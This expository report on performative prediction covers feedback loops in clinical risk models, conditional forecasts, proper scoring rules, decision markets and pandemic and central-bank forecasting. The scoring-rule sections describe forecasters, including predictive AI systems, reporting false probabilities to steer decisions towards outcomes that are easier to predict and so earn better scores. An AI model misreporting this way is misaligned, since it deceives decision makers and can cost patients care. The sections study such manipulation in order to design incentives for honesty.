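# Removing feedback loops by changing what a model predicts

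## How a deployed prediction changes the data it learns from

A predictive model uses what is known about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient will deteriorate or a borrower will default. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, and standard machine learning theory assumes that new cases will come from the same distribution. That assumption is reasonable for rainfall, because a forecast doesn't affect the weather, but it fails when acting on the estimate changes the outcome. If a hospital gives extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk, it changes what happens to them, and the next version of the model learns from records that the earlier version helped shape. This cycle is called a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning its usual term for the wider phenomenon, calling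 a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the worry that predictions can change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928, he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the economy it described. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone.

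Model builders can respond to a feedback loop in two broad ways. They can keep the loop and look for a model that performs well within it, or they can change the prediction task to remove whatever the decision influences from the model's inputs or its target. For example, a hospital might predict what would happen to a patient without treatment instead of what will happen. This report covers the second approach. To evaluate it, we need some notation and a clear account of where the loop enters the task.

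For each case, let $X$ be the features the model uses to make its prediction, such as age, blood pressure and past admissions. Let $A$ be the action somebody takes afterwards, with $A=1$ for treatment and $A=0$ for none, and let $Y$ be the outcome, with $Y=1$ if the patient deteriorates. The label is the value of $Y$ that reaches the training data, which is normally the outcome but can be missing. The policy is the rule, human or automatic, for choosing each case's action. $Y^a$ is the outcome the case would have under action $a$. Every patient has both a $Y^0$ and a $Y^1$, but only one happens, so $Y=Y^1$ if the patient is treated and $Y=Y^0$ otherwise.

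A model that developers train on recorded outcomes in the ordinary way makes a factual prediction, an estimate of what will happen under whatever actions people in fact take. Written out, it is

$$P(Y=1\mid X=x)=\sum_a P(A=a\mid X=x)\,P(Y^a=1\mid X=x,A=a).$$

The first factor on the right is the policy. If staff change their habits, the left-hand side changes even if no patient's physiology does. A counterfactual target such as $P(Y^0=1\mid X=x)$, the risk without treatment, does not depend on the policy. Estimating it from the records is a separate and harder problem, and may not be possible.

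### Four ways into the data

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses Pagan and colleagues' taxonomy of feedback loops. Four of its types matter here because each corrupts a different part of the data.

The action taken on a prediction can change the outcome. In the standard example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This changes the relation between the applicant's features and $Y$, even if the features stay the same.

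An outcome may also be recorded only after certain actions. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it approved, so rejected applications have no label. Nobody's ability to repay has changed, but the next model learns only from applicants the previous model selected.

A model's inputs can also reflect earlier decisions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of previous loans, a common input to credit models, as an example of a feature that can only increase. It increases when a lender approves a loan, so it depends partly on the applicant and partly on what earlier lenders, and possibly their models, decided. A new model that relies on this count treats those decisions as if they were evidence about the applicant.

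A deployed prediction can also change who appears in the data. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient triage system that alters which patients arrive. Suppose such a system sends callers with low predicted risk to their family doctor. The hospital then has no features or outcomes for them, whereas the lender kept the rejected applicant's form. The relation between symptoms and illness hasn't changed, but the mix of patients has, and over many rounds of retraining a group can gradually disappear from the data.

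Real systems usually combine several of these loops, and a repair for one does little for the others. For example, predicting the untreated risk deals with an action that changes the outcome, but not with a feature that records last week's treatment. A loop can also form without any decision by the institution when people alter their own features to get a better score, which researchers call strategic classification. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the bank might well solve the problem of rates that cause defaults by predicting default separately for each interest rate. They add that applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score are harder to deal with, because they undo the correlations that the model learned.

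### A ward where no announced risk is right

This invented example isolates the case in which the action changes the outcome. A hospital ward has a group of patients who look alike on every feature. Treatment reduces the share of them who deteriorate from 40% to 10%. Staff treat a patient when the predicted risk exceeds 30%. The hospital trains its first model on records from before anyone used the treatment, and retrains it after each period on that period's patients.

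| Model | Predicted risk | What staff do | Share who deteriorate | Risk if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any treatment | 40% | Treat | 10% | 40% |
| Retrained on the period that followed | 10% | Don't treat | 40% | 40% |
| Retrained once more | 40% | Treat | 10% | 40% |

The cycle of training and deployment repeats indefinitely. Each model accurately summarizes its training data but makes wrong predictions about the patients it is later used on.

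More data would not help, because no correct number exists for the model to find. Write $R(p)$ for the share of patients who deteriorate when the hospital announces a risk of $p$. Then $R(p)=10\%$ for any $p$ above 30%, and $R(p)=40\%$ for any $p$ at or below it. A correct announcement needs $p=R(p)$. If $p$ is above 30%, the true figure is 10%, which isn't above 30%. If $p$ is 30% or lower, the true figure is 40%, which is. The last column of the table, meanwhile, never moves. "This patient's risk if untreated is 40%" is true whether staff treat or not, and it stays true when they change their minds. (Learning it is another story, since after the first model goes live there is a whole period with no untreated patients in it.)

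Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of the same effect. The outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least one half and always 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Pooling old and new records doesn't fix the ward's problem either. With equal batches, the pooled estimate goes 40%, 25%, 30%, 32.5%, 28%, 30%, 31.4%, and approaches the 30% threshold, while staff treat in about one period out of three. The estimate ends up matching the average rate across periods but not the rate in any single period.

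The impossibility depends on the sharp threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a result from the 1950s, due to Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and separately to Herbert Simon, that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. The argument uses the intermediate value theorem. A continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. Suppose the ward's staff treated nobody at a predicted risk of 20%, everybody at 40%, and a steadily rising share in between. Then a forecast of 28% would be correct, because staff would treat 40% of the patients and 28% of all patients would deteriorate.

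Randomising the forecast also solves the problem, even with the sharp threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that there is always a randomised predictor that is calibrated on average, meaning that predictions match outcomes in expectation, however abruptly the response changes with the forecast. To construct it, one runs an online calibration algorithm on a stream of cases, keeps the prediction rule from every round, and picks one of those rules at random for each new case. In the ward, the result would be something like announcing exactly 30% two times out of three and slightly above 30% otherwise. Staff would then treat a third of the patients, 30% of all patients would deteriorate, and the average forecast would be 30%.

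This qualification is real, but it gives the staff nothing they can use. The forecast is nearly the same for everyone, while the actual risk is 10% for some people and 40% for the rest. Separating the 30% forecasts from the slightly higher ones would immediately reveal the difference, but the guarantee covers only checks that vary smoothly with the forecast. Perdomo notes more generally that a predictor can pass all such checks and still explain none of the variance in outcomes.

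### Prophecies that come true and prophecies that defeat themselves

The ward's forecast is self-defeating because a high number triggers the treatment that makes it wrong. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, if it prompts an action that brings about the predicted outcome. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) review both kinds of forecast in intensive care and build an illustrative case of each.

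One example of a self-fulfilling prediction involves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. Because ECMO is scarce and risky, a hospital doesn't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model fitted to data from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When developers later retrain the model on such patients, the estimate falls to 0%, and the exclusion becomes permanent.

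In the self-defeating case, a model forecasts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high risk, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall doesn't happen. Hospitals normally evaluate a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, so this one will appear to overestimate risk, and the error will appear larger the better the treatment works. In the invented ward, the first model would seem to overestimate risk by a factor of four, although its 40% prediction was exactly the risk patients faced before staff treated them.

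Self-fulfilling loops are harder to notice than self-defeating ones, which produce visible errors. To extend the ECMO case with made-up numbers, suppose the technology has improved so that 30% of transplant patients would survive on the machine and none without it. Under the 10% rule, two forecasts are now correct. If the hospital forecasts 30%, patients get ECMO and 30% survive. If it forecasts 0%, they don't get ECMO and none survive. A hospital that starts from the 0% forecast will find it right every time. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that improvements in ECMO would go unnoticed under a rigid rule. Their cases are constructed to show a mechanism and don't measure how often it occurs, but Fybish and Susnjak point to medical literature in which self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions directly affected survival.

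### Leaving the loop in place and modelling it

The rival approach accepts that the model changes the data and asks for a model that does well anyway. Its central device, from Perdomo and colleagues, is the distribution map. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. With a loss $\ell$ that scores each prediction against its outcome, the performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

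$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model that affects its own data can be judged by two standards. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it induces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would induce. Neither property implies the other.

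A developer can test for stability with relatively little work by deploying the model, collecting the new data, retraining, and seeing whether anything changes. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the data distribution doesn't react too strongly to the model. They measure the reaction by a sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which bounds how far the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters, and require $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the loss and $\beta$ its smoothness. If any of these conditions fails, there are examples in which retraining never converges.

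With squared error, the bound is $\varepsilon<1$. Under the ward's gradual policy, which runs from 20% to 40%, each extra point of announced risk lowers the share of patients who deteriorate by 1.5 points, which is above the bound. A forecast of 28% would be correct, but retraining moves away from it and ends up alternating between 40% and 10%, as before. If staff increase treatment more gradually, from nobody at 10% to everybody at 50%, each extra point lowers the share by 0.75 points, which is below the bound, and retraining converges on about 27%.

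The hospital's forecast is then correct for the group but not for any patient in it, since those who got treatment faced a 10% risk and the others 40%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model, even though a better one may exist. The 0% survival forecast for ECMO is a stable point in this sense. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal, so they study how to minimise performative risk directly. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is well behaved and the sensitivity is small, so the gap between them depends a good deal on how strongly people respond to the model.

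The optimal prediction can be an exaggeration. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts, one that a model can reduce by learning the current data better and one that it can reduce by steering the world towards data that are easier to predict. In the ward with the gentle policy, the optimal prediction is 34%, but only 22% of patients deteriorate when it is announced. Its squared error is 0.186, against 0.198 for the stable prediction of 27%, which matches the actual rate. The exaggeration lowers the error because it gets more patients into treatment, which makes deterioration rarer and so easier to forecast.

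The most accurate forecast can be good for patients, but in the ECMO case it is the one that leads to all of them dying. If the model predicts 30% survival, it remains uncertain who will live, and the squared error is 0.21. If it predicts 0%, everybody dies as predicted and the error is zero, so 0% is the performatively optimal forecast when only accuracy counts. Researchers in this field know the problem, and the framework lets them write a loss that rewards good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. But somebody then has to decide which outcomes to favor, and the model's output is no longer simply a report of risk.

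Certifying an optimum also takes far more knowledge than certifying a stable point. A developer can certify a stable point from the data of one deployment, but to certify an optimum, the developer must know how every alternative model would have performed on the data its own deployment would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues grade methods by the access they need to the distribution map. The least demanding methods need only samples from real deployments, which are slow and expensive to collect. A simulator of the response makes samples easier to get. Other methods need an explicit mathematical model of how each case shifts in reaction to the deployed model, or even of the whole resulting distribution. Developers can try to fit such a model from trial deployments, but small samples and wrong assumptions about the form of the response introduce errors. And if all the data come from one fixed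 model, each kind of case has received only one prediction, so the records don't show what a different prediction would have done.

There is little evidence that any of this works outside theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Most experiments add an artificial response to a fixed dataset. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used a public credit-scoring dataset and simulated applicants who adjust their features.

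A simpler objection applies to the ward, whose distribution map consists of the 40% untreated risk, the 10% treated risk and the 30% rule. A developer who knows enough to compute the optimal announcement already knows both risks and could give them to the staff instead.

### Which number the user needs

Giving the staff the untreated risk ends the oscillation by replacing the quantity the original model predicted with a different one. How much is lost in any such redesign therefore depends on what the user needs from the prediction.

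Someone planning beds for the ward needs the factual risk, which reflects the treatment policy. If a hundred patients from this group arrive and staff treat all of them, about ten will deteriorate. A planner who used the untreated risk would prepare forty beds and leave about thirty empty. A clinician deciding whether to treat a patient needs the untreated risk, ideally alongside the treated risk. The factual risk of 10% is useless or even harmful to her, because it is low only if she treats. If she withholds treatment because of it, the patient's risk is 40%.

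Balcarcel and colleagues make much the same distinction between models that only assess risk, for which causal methods may be unnecessary, and models that inform treatment. They add that a model can influence treatment indirectly. The planner's 10% is therefore safe only as long as the clinicians don't start using it.

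## Forecasting separately for each possible response

A conditional forecast gives the ward's clinician two risks, 40% if she leaves the patient untreated and 10% if she treats him. She can use both to decide, and her decision doesn't make either number wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give climate projections as a familiar example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecasts global temperatures under several pollution scenarios. If a government reads these forecasts and cuts emissions, that doesn't refute the projection for high emissions, which applies only if emissions are high.

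This removes the loop if the forecast affects the outcome through the action and in no other way. Let $F$ be the forecast that somebody issues. The outcome given the action is forecast-invariant if

$$P(Y\mid A,\mathrm{do}(F))=P(Y\mid A)$$

for every possible $F$, where $\mathrm{do}(F)$ stands for setting the forecast to $F$ by hand, as an experimenter would.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple model of Covid-19. Without social distancing there are certain to be many infections, and with it there are certain to be few. Policy makers impose distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. As in the ward example, no single number can be right. If the forecaster instead reports a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and policy makers choose the option with the lower number, they impose distancing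 and few infections follow. The forecast is correct, and it would also have been correct if they had ignored it.

### Paths from the forecast to the outcome

A causal graph helps to check whether the condition holds. It has a point for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. The favourable case is $F\rightarrow A\rightarrow Y$, where the forecast influences the action and the action influences the outcome.

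Information can travel along such paths, and the rules of d-separation determine when holding something fixed closes them. Holding an intermediate step fixed closes a path that runs through it. For example, among patients who all received the same treatment, it no longer matters whether the forecast was high or low. Holding a common cause fixed also closes a path that runs through it. But where two arrows point at the same quantity, the path between their sources starts out closed, and holding that quantity fixed opens it. If holding $A$ fixed leaves every path between $F$ and $Y$ closed, then $A$ d-separates them.

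Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues shows that if $A$ d-separates $F$ from $Y$, then the outcome given the action is forecast-invariant in every system that fits the graph, and each of those systems has a correct conditional forecast. It also shows the converse. If a path leads from the forecast to the outcome without going through $A$, one can construct a mechanism along it that makes any otherwise correct forecast wrong, which was the ward's original problem. The theorem concerns only what the graph guarantees, so a particular system may have a correct forecast without d-separation, as the ward did when staff increased treatment gradually. To rely on that, a developer has to know how strongly people respond as well as which arrows exist.

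It is easy to overlook one of the ways a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a high forecast on the chart also makes nurses check the patient every hour, and the checks catch enough problems early to lower the untreated risk from 40% to 25%. The 40% forecast is now wrong for untreated patients because it led to the checks. The hospital can fix this by counting the checks as part of the response and making four forecasts, one for each combination of treatment and checks. But each additional yes-or-no response doubles the number of forecasts, so ten yes-or-no responses in total require 1,024.

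The same problem arises when the listed actions are too coarse. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) imagines a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. A forecast that she won't enjoy a restaurant might lead her to order something cheap there, so the forecast still influences the meal. Hudson shows that a decision maker with honest forecasters can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 options. This makes a more detailed list manageable, but someone still has to work out which details to include.

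An unrecorded common cause of the action and the outcome can create the same problem. Suppose half of the ward's patients look worse at the bedside, which staff notice but don't write down. These patients have a 60% risk untreated and 15% treated, and the others have 20% and 5%, so the averages are still 40% and 10%. If the forecast leads staff to treat everyone, 10% of the treated patients deteriorate, but if it leads them to treat only those who look worse, 15% do. The deterioration rate among treated patients therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects patients only through treatment. This happens because both the forecast and the patient's appearance influence treatment, so looking only at treated patients can create an association between them. For example, a patient who was treated despite a reassuring forecast probably looked ill.

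This kind of error can sustain itself. When staff treat only the half of patients who look worse, 15% of the treated and 20% of the untreated deteriorate, so treatment appears to lower the risk by 5 points when it really lowers it by 30. If staff extend treatment to everyone only when the announced benefit exceeds 20 points, they will keep treating the same half, and the next records will show 15% and 20% again. The model describes the two groups accurately, but a clinician who takes the difference between them as the effect of treatment will greatly underestimate the benefit. Recording how sick each patient looks to staff would solve the problem, since Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts that use recorded features of the case. In general, estimating the forecast for each response from past data is a separate problem.

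### Why a correct forecast may not be the best-paid one

Even if forecast-invariance holds, so that a correct conditional forecast exists, somebody still has to supply it. The standard way to reward a forecaster is a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a payment. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster maximises her expected payment only by reporting what she believes. The Brier score is one such rule. It is minus the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It rewards honesty as long as the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. With conditional forecasts, however, the decision maker can score only the forecast for the response she chooses, and the forecaster can influence that choice.

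Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper on decision rules. Put in terms of a company that must choose between two advertising campaigns, the bold campaign has a 50% chance of success and the routine one 25%. The company runs whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances truthfully, the company runs the bold campaign, and the expected Brier score is $-0.25$. If the forecaster reports 20% for the bold campaign and 25% for the routine one, the company runs the routine one, and the expected score is

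$$-0.25\times(0.75)^2-0.75\times(0.25)^2\approx-0.19.$$

The lie improves the model's expected score because a 25% chance is easier to forecast than an even one. It carries no risk, since nobody will learn how the bold campaign would have done. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct, because it is right about the option the company chooses, but not counterfactually correct, because it is wrong about the other option.

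Conditional forecasts don't solve the problem in the ECMO example either. A forecaster who reports 0% survival both with and without the machine still gets a perfect score, because the hospital then withholds the machine and every patient dies. The forecast for survival with the machine is false, but the hospital never tests it. The ward example happens to avoid this problem because treatment there makes outcomes more predictable as well as better. Honest forecasts score $-0.09$, while forecasts that discourage staff from treating score at best $-0.24$.

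Fitting an ordinary regression to past records doesn't create this incentive, because the regression's predictions can't change past outcomes. The incentive arises when people are paid for their forecasts, and when an institution compares models by their scores after deployment. A hospital that tries several vendors' models and keeps the one with the best Brier score could end up with the most misleading one without anyone intending it. Hudson's examples of how a predictive AI system could come to influence outcomes for the sake of its score include selection, economic competition, and searching for the prediction with the highest expected score.

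Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably give a single forecaster an incentive to be honest. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility that covers any response to the forecast. For practically any ordinary scoring rule, there is a forecast-invariant system in which the highest-scoring forecast is wrong even about the branch that gets taken. In one such system, one action has outcomes that are easy to predict and another has outcomes that are hard to predict. The decision maker picks the hard one unless the forecast for the easy one contains a particular small error. The forecaster makes that error on purpose, because it lowers the score less than having to predict the hard action's outcomes would. This decision maker is contrived. The theorem rules out a single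 scoring rule that works for every possible response, but not schemes that use more information about the decision or ask more of the people involved.

### Four ways to pay for honesty

The table compares four such schemes on the advertising example. It gives the forecaster's expected reward for an honest report of 50% and 25% and for a dishonest report of 20% and 25%.

| Payment | Honest report | Misleading report |
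|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the chosen campaign | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Success of the campaign plus a small accuracy bonus | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Penalty only for the gap between forecast and true chance | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice, with scores divided by the odds of the choice | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| Score relative to an honest rival | 0 | −0.09 |

A company can pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If it pays 1 for a successful campaign and 0 for a failure, the forecaster wants the company to run the bold campaign and has no reason to understate its chances. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that honest reporting maximises this reward, but so does any other report that leads to the same choice. A forecaster who puts the bold campaign at 90% earns as much as one who puts it at 50%. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a strictly proper score, scaled down so it can never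 outweigh the difference in value between two actions. In the example, this score adds at most 0.2, less than the 0.25 difference between the campaigns' chances of success, and 50% becomes the best report for the bold campaign.

To use this scheme, the decision maker must know the smallest difference in value between any two actions and be able to state how much she values every outcome. Hudson objects that preferences are often hard to specify, and that an outcome might change the decision maker's preferences or her ability to report honestly. This objection is minor for a choice between two campaigns, but serious for a hospital that has to weigh survival against suffering and the use of a scarce machine.

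Another approach stops charging forecasters for unpredictability. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$, when the true chance is $p$, splits into two parts:

$$(p-f)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first part is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect forecast. Misreporting paid in the example because it reduced the second part. Boeken and colleagues propose to score only the first, which they call the divergence. The decision maker doesn't know $p$, but with several similar cases she can estimate the divergence for an action from the observed share of positive outcomes $\hat p$ among the $n$ cases that received it:

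$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The subtraction corrects for the chance difference between the observed share and the true one. If the forecast for treated patients is 10% and 3 out of 20 deteriorate, the estimate is about $-0.004$. It is negative because the gap between the forecast and the observed share is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. The estimate is right on average with two or more cases, but it doesn't work for a decision that happens only once.

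As the table shows, both reports get a penalty of zero under this scheme, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying about the bold campaign but also loses nothing. Scoring the divergence penalizes errors about a branch only if the decision maker sometimes takes that branch.

One reason to randomise the choice between responses is that forecasters can otherwise profit by misleading the person who chooses. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies markets in which experts earn money by improving on the current forecast for each option. In its example, a manager will hire one of two developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%, while an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. She can't improve the forecast for B, so she profits only if the manager hires A. She can bring that about by pretending that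 B is incompetent.

In their remedy, the manager gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the expert's score for the chosen option by that chance. If an option has a one-in-twenty chance, its score is multiplied by twenty when the manager picks it. On average, the expert's reward is the sum of the scores she would get if the manager could test every option, so she can't raise it by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen if honesty is to be the expert's only best strategy.

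Choosing at random is demanding, because the decision maker must sometimes take an action she expects to be worse. She can make this rare, but scores are divided by the probability of the action taken, so a one-in-a-thousand chance makes a score a thousand times larger. Chen and colleagues show that the most she might have to pay grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Random choice may be acceptable in advertising, but with patients it means sometimes withholding a treatment that the staff believe in. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts about observable proxies for the consequences instead, so that their scores don't depend on the decision and it need not be random. The scheme then depends on how closely the proxies follow the consequences that matter.

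Hudson's solution makes two or more forecasters compete. Each reports on every option and receives an ordinary proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. The decision maker uses the more favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. Suppose the bold campaign's true chance of success is 50%, and one forecaster reports 20% while the other reports 50%. The company believes the 50% and runs the campaign, and the forecaster who reported 20% loses 0.09 to the rival on average. If both report 20%, the company runs the routine campaign and both earn zero, but either could gain an average of 0.09 by switching to the truth. Neither benefits when the chosen option is easier to predict, because that raises the rival's score just as much.

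Hudson proves that with this scheme the decision maker takes her truly preferred action whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own report. Their forecasts for that action are then honest as well. For the other actions, honesty costs them nothing, but the reward for it is weak. A further theorem shows that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee. (Paying for success escapes the theorem because it favours some outcomes over others.)

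The proof makes the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Two models fitted to the same biased records will tend to make the same mistakes, and competition between them won't reveal those mistakes. Hudson's experiments are encouraging but small. They simulate decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes, and train models in a way that lets them improve their scores by influencing which action is chosen. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's payoff stopped improving. When models competed under zero-sum scoring, both measures of accuracy and the payoff rose.

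These schemes also assume that forecasters care only about their reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses experts who have a stake in the decision itself, a possibility Othman and Sandholm had set aside. A surgeon forecasting the results of surgery might be such an expert.

### What happens under retraining

Boeken and colleagues show that developers who fit a model to data can get a correct conditional forecast from a single round of retraining, whatever model they start with. The result assumes that the outcome given the action is forecast-invariant, that every action keeps some chance of being taken whatever the forecast, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. It also requires a strictly proper score and enough data. Retraining again changes nothing, so the model is performatively stable. Unlike the convergence result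 of Perdomo and colleagues, this one does not require a limit on how sharply people react to the forecast.

The model is also performatively optimal, but only if the developer measures risk by the divergence. Under ordinary squared error, a misleading forecast can still score better by steering people towards predictable outcomes.

The ward almost immediately stops meeting the condition that every action keeps some chance of being chosen. Since the predicted risk is 40% without treatment and 10% with it, staff treat everybody. After that, the hospital can use new records to check only the 10% figure, while the 40% figure still rests on data from before the treatment existed. If better nursing lowered the untreated risk to 12%, treatment might no longer justify its side effects, and the hospital would have no way to notice. This is better than the original oscillation, since patients get the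 treatment they need as long as the old figure holds, but the loop still limits what the hospital can learn.

Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. Their theory also covers only discrete actions, such as a choice between three doses, and not yet a dose that can take any value.

### Pandemic scenarios

Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub released 14 rounds of conditional forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths, each covering the next 12 to 52 weeks. Four to nine teams took part in each round. Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two levels of one assumption with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Some of these assumptions were about decisions and others were about the virus.

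Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared the projections with what happened. Since no scenario came true exactly, they first had to decide which had come closest. They discarded the weeks after a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant in the United States. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions best matched the recorded vaccine coverage and later estimates of the variants' properties, or two if the data didn't show which matched better. That left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. Unanticipated variants cut half of the rounds short, after 22 weeks on average, and Omicron made another round obsolete before the hub could release it.

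In the weeks that remained, the hub's combined projections were useful but overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true figure about 79% of the time, against roughly 40% for the typical individual model. Howerton and colleagues also used an error score that penalises both misses and wide intervals. The hub's error was 39% to 58% lower than that of a simple model that assumed current levels would continue. It was 41% to 104% higher than that of ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, though these used more recent data for most of the period. The hub's median projection anticipated only 24% of rises.

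If the models were good and the matching was sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have had the best scores. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues take the other 18 as a sign that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The hub also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although its assumptions covered most later estimates of how transmissible Delta was. One explanation they offer is that people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer, a change the scenarios hadn't specified. If people also relax after reading a reassuring projection, their behaviour is another way the forecast affects the outcome.

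Howerton and colleagues could not check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures because they found no adequate data on how far people complied. The action in the stylised Covid example is a measure of this kind, so nobody could establish which branch had occurred. Howerton and colleagues also didn't evaluate the differences between scenarios, which policy makers need when deciding on an intervention. The hub's projections informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022, but there is no record of that autumn without the recommendation. A good score on the scenario that happened is some evidence for the model behind both scenarios, but the estimated benefit of the boosters could still be wrong.

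### Interest rates and the missing overall probability

A central bank that forecasts inflation has to assume something about the interest rate, which it sets itself. *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* compares three assumptions: that the rate stays constant, that it follows the path implied by market prices, or that it follows a path chosen by the bank's policy committee. Most countries began with the constant rate, and the Bank of England used it until 2004. A constant-rate forecast resembles the ward's forecast of untreated risk, since a forecast of high inflation at an unchanged rate is a reason to raise the rate.

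Assuming a constant interest rate became a problem between 2004 and 2006, when many central banks planned to raise rates at a measured pace. Many switched to forecasts based on the rate path that markets expected. New Zealand's central bank was already using its own projected path, and those of Norway and Sweden later did the same. Practices still differed in 2024, when the ECB described its own projections and the Bank of England's as based on market expectations, while New Zealand, Norway and Sweden published forecasts for a rate path consistent with meeting their inflation targets.

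Conditioning a forecast on the interest rate path that markets expect can bring back part of the feedback loop. If the forecast shows inflation exceeding the target on that path, traders may conclude that the central bank will raise rates further, and change the path they expect. The forecast still holds for the old path, but publishing it has made that path less likely.

In theory, forecasts should be most accurate when they use the central bank's own expected interest rate path and least accurate when they assume a constant rate. *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* tested this with forecasts of interest rates, inflation and output growth from the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank, and found hardly any significant differences in accuracy. This is evidence that assuming a constant rate doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, but it comes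 from only two banks, and a modest difference is hard to detect in a short series of forecasts.

When a bank publishes a forecast for its own expected path, it adds a prediction of its own action, which conditional forecasts leave out. A single overall probability requires such a prediction.

The ward's bed planner needs to know how many patients staff will treat, because 13% of patients will deteriorate if staff treat 90% of them and 25% will if staff treat half. Someone therefore has to forecast what the staff will do, and that forecast can create its own feedback loop if the staff see it and react. A central bank is in a better position because the decision it is predicting is its own.

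## Removing inputs that record earlier decisions

Conditional forecasts change a model's output, but developers can also keep the output and remove inputs that record earlier decisions about a case, such as the number of previous loans in a credit model. Hospital records contain many such inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can score well by raising its estimate whenever it finds an antibiotic order. Its warning then repeats a judgment the doctors have already made.

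In the version of the ward where half of the patients look worse in a way nobody records, those patients have an untreated risk of 60%, and the others have a risk of 20%. Leaving treatment aside, if staff order a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria, for exactly the patients who look worse, a model that uses the order as an input will learn to predict 60% for patients with an order and 20% for those without. Such a model is usually measured by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who doesn't. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Using the order raises the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.71. But until staff have examined the patients and placed their orders, the model predicts 20% for everyone, and its AUROC is only 0.5.

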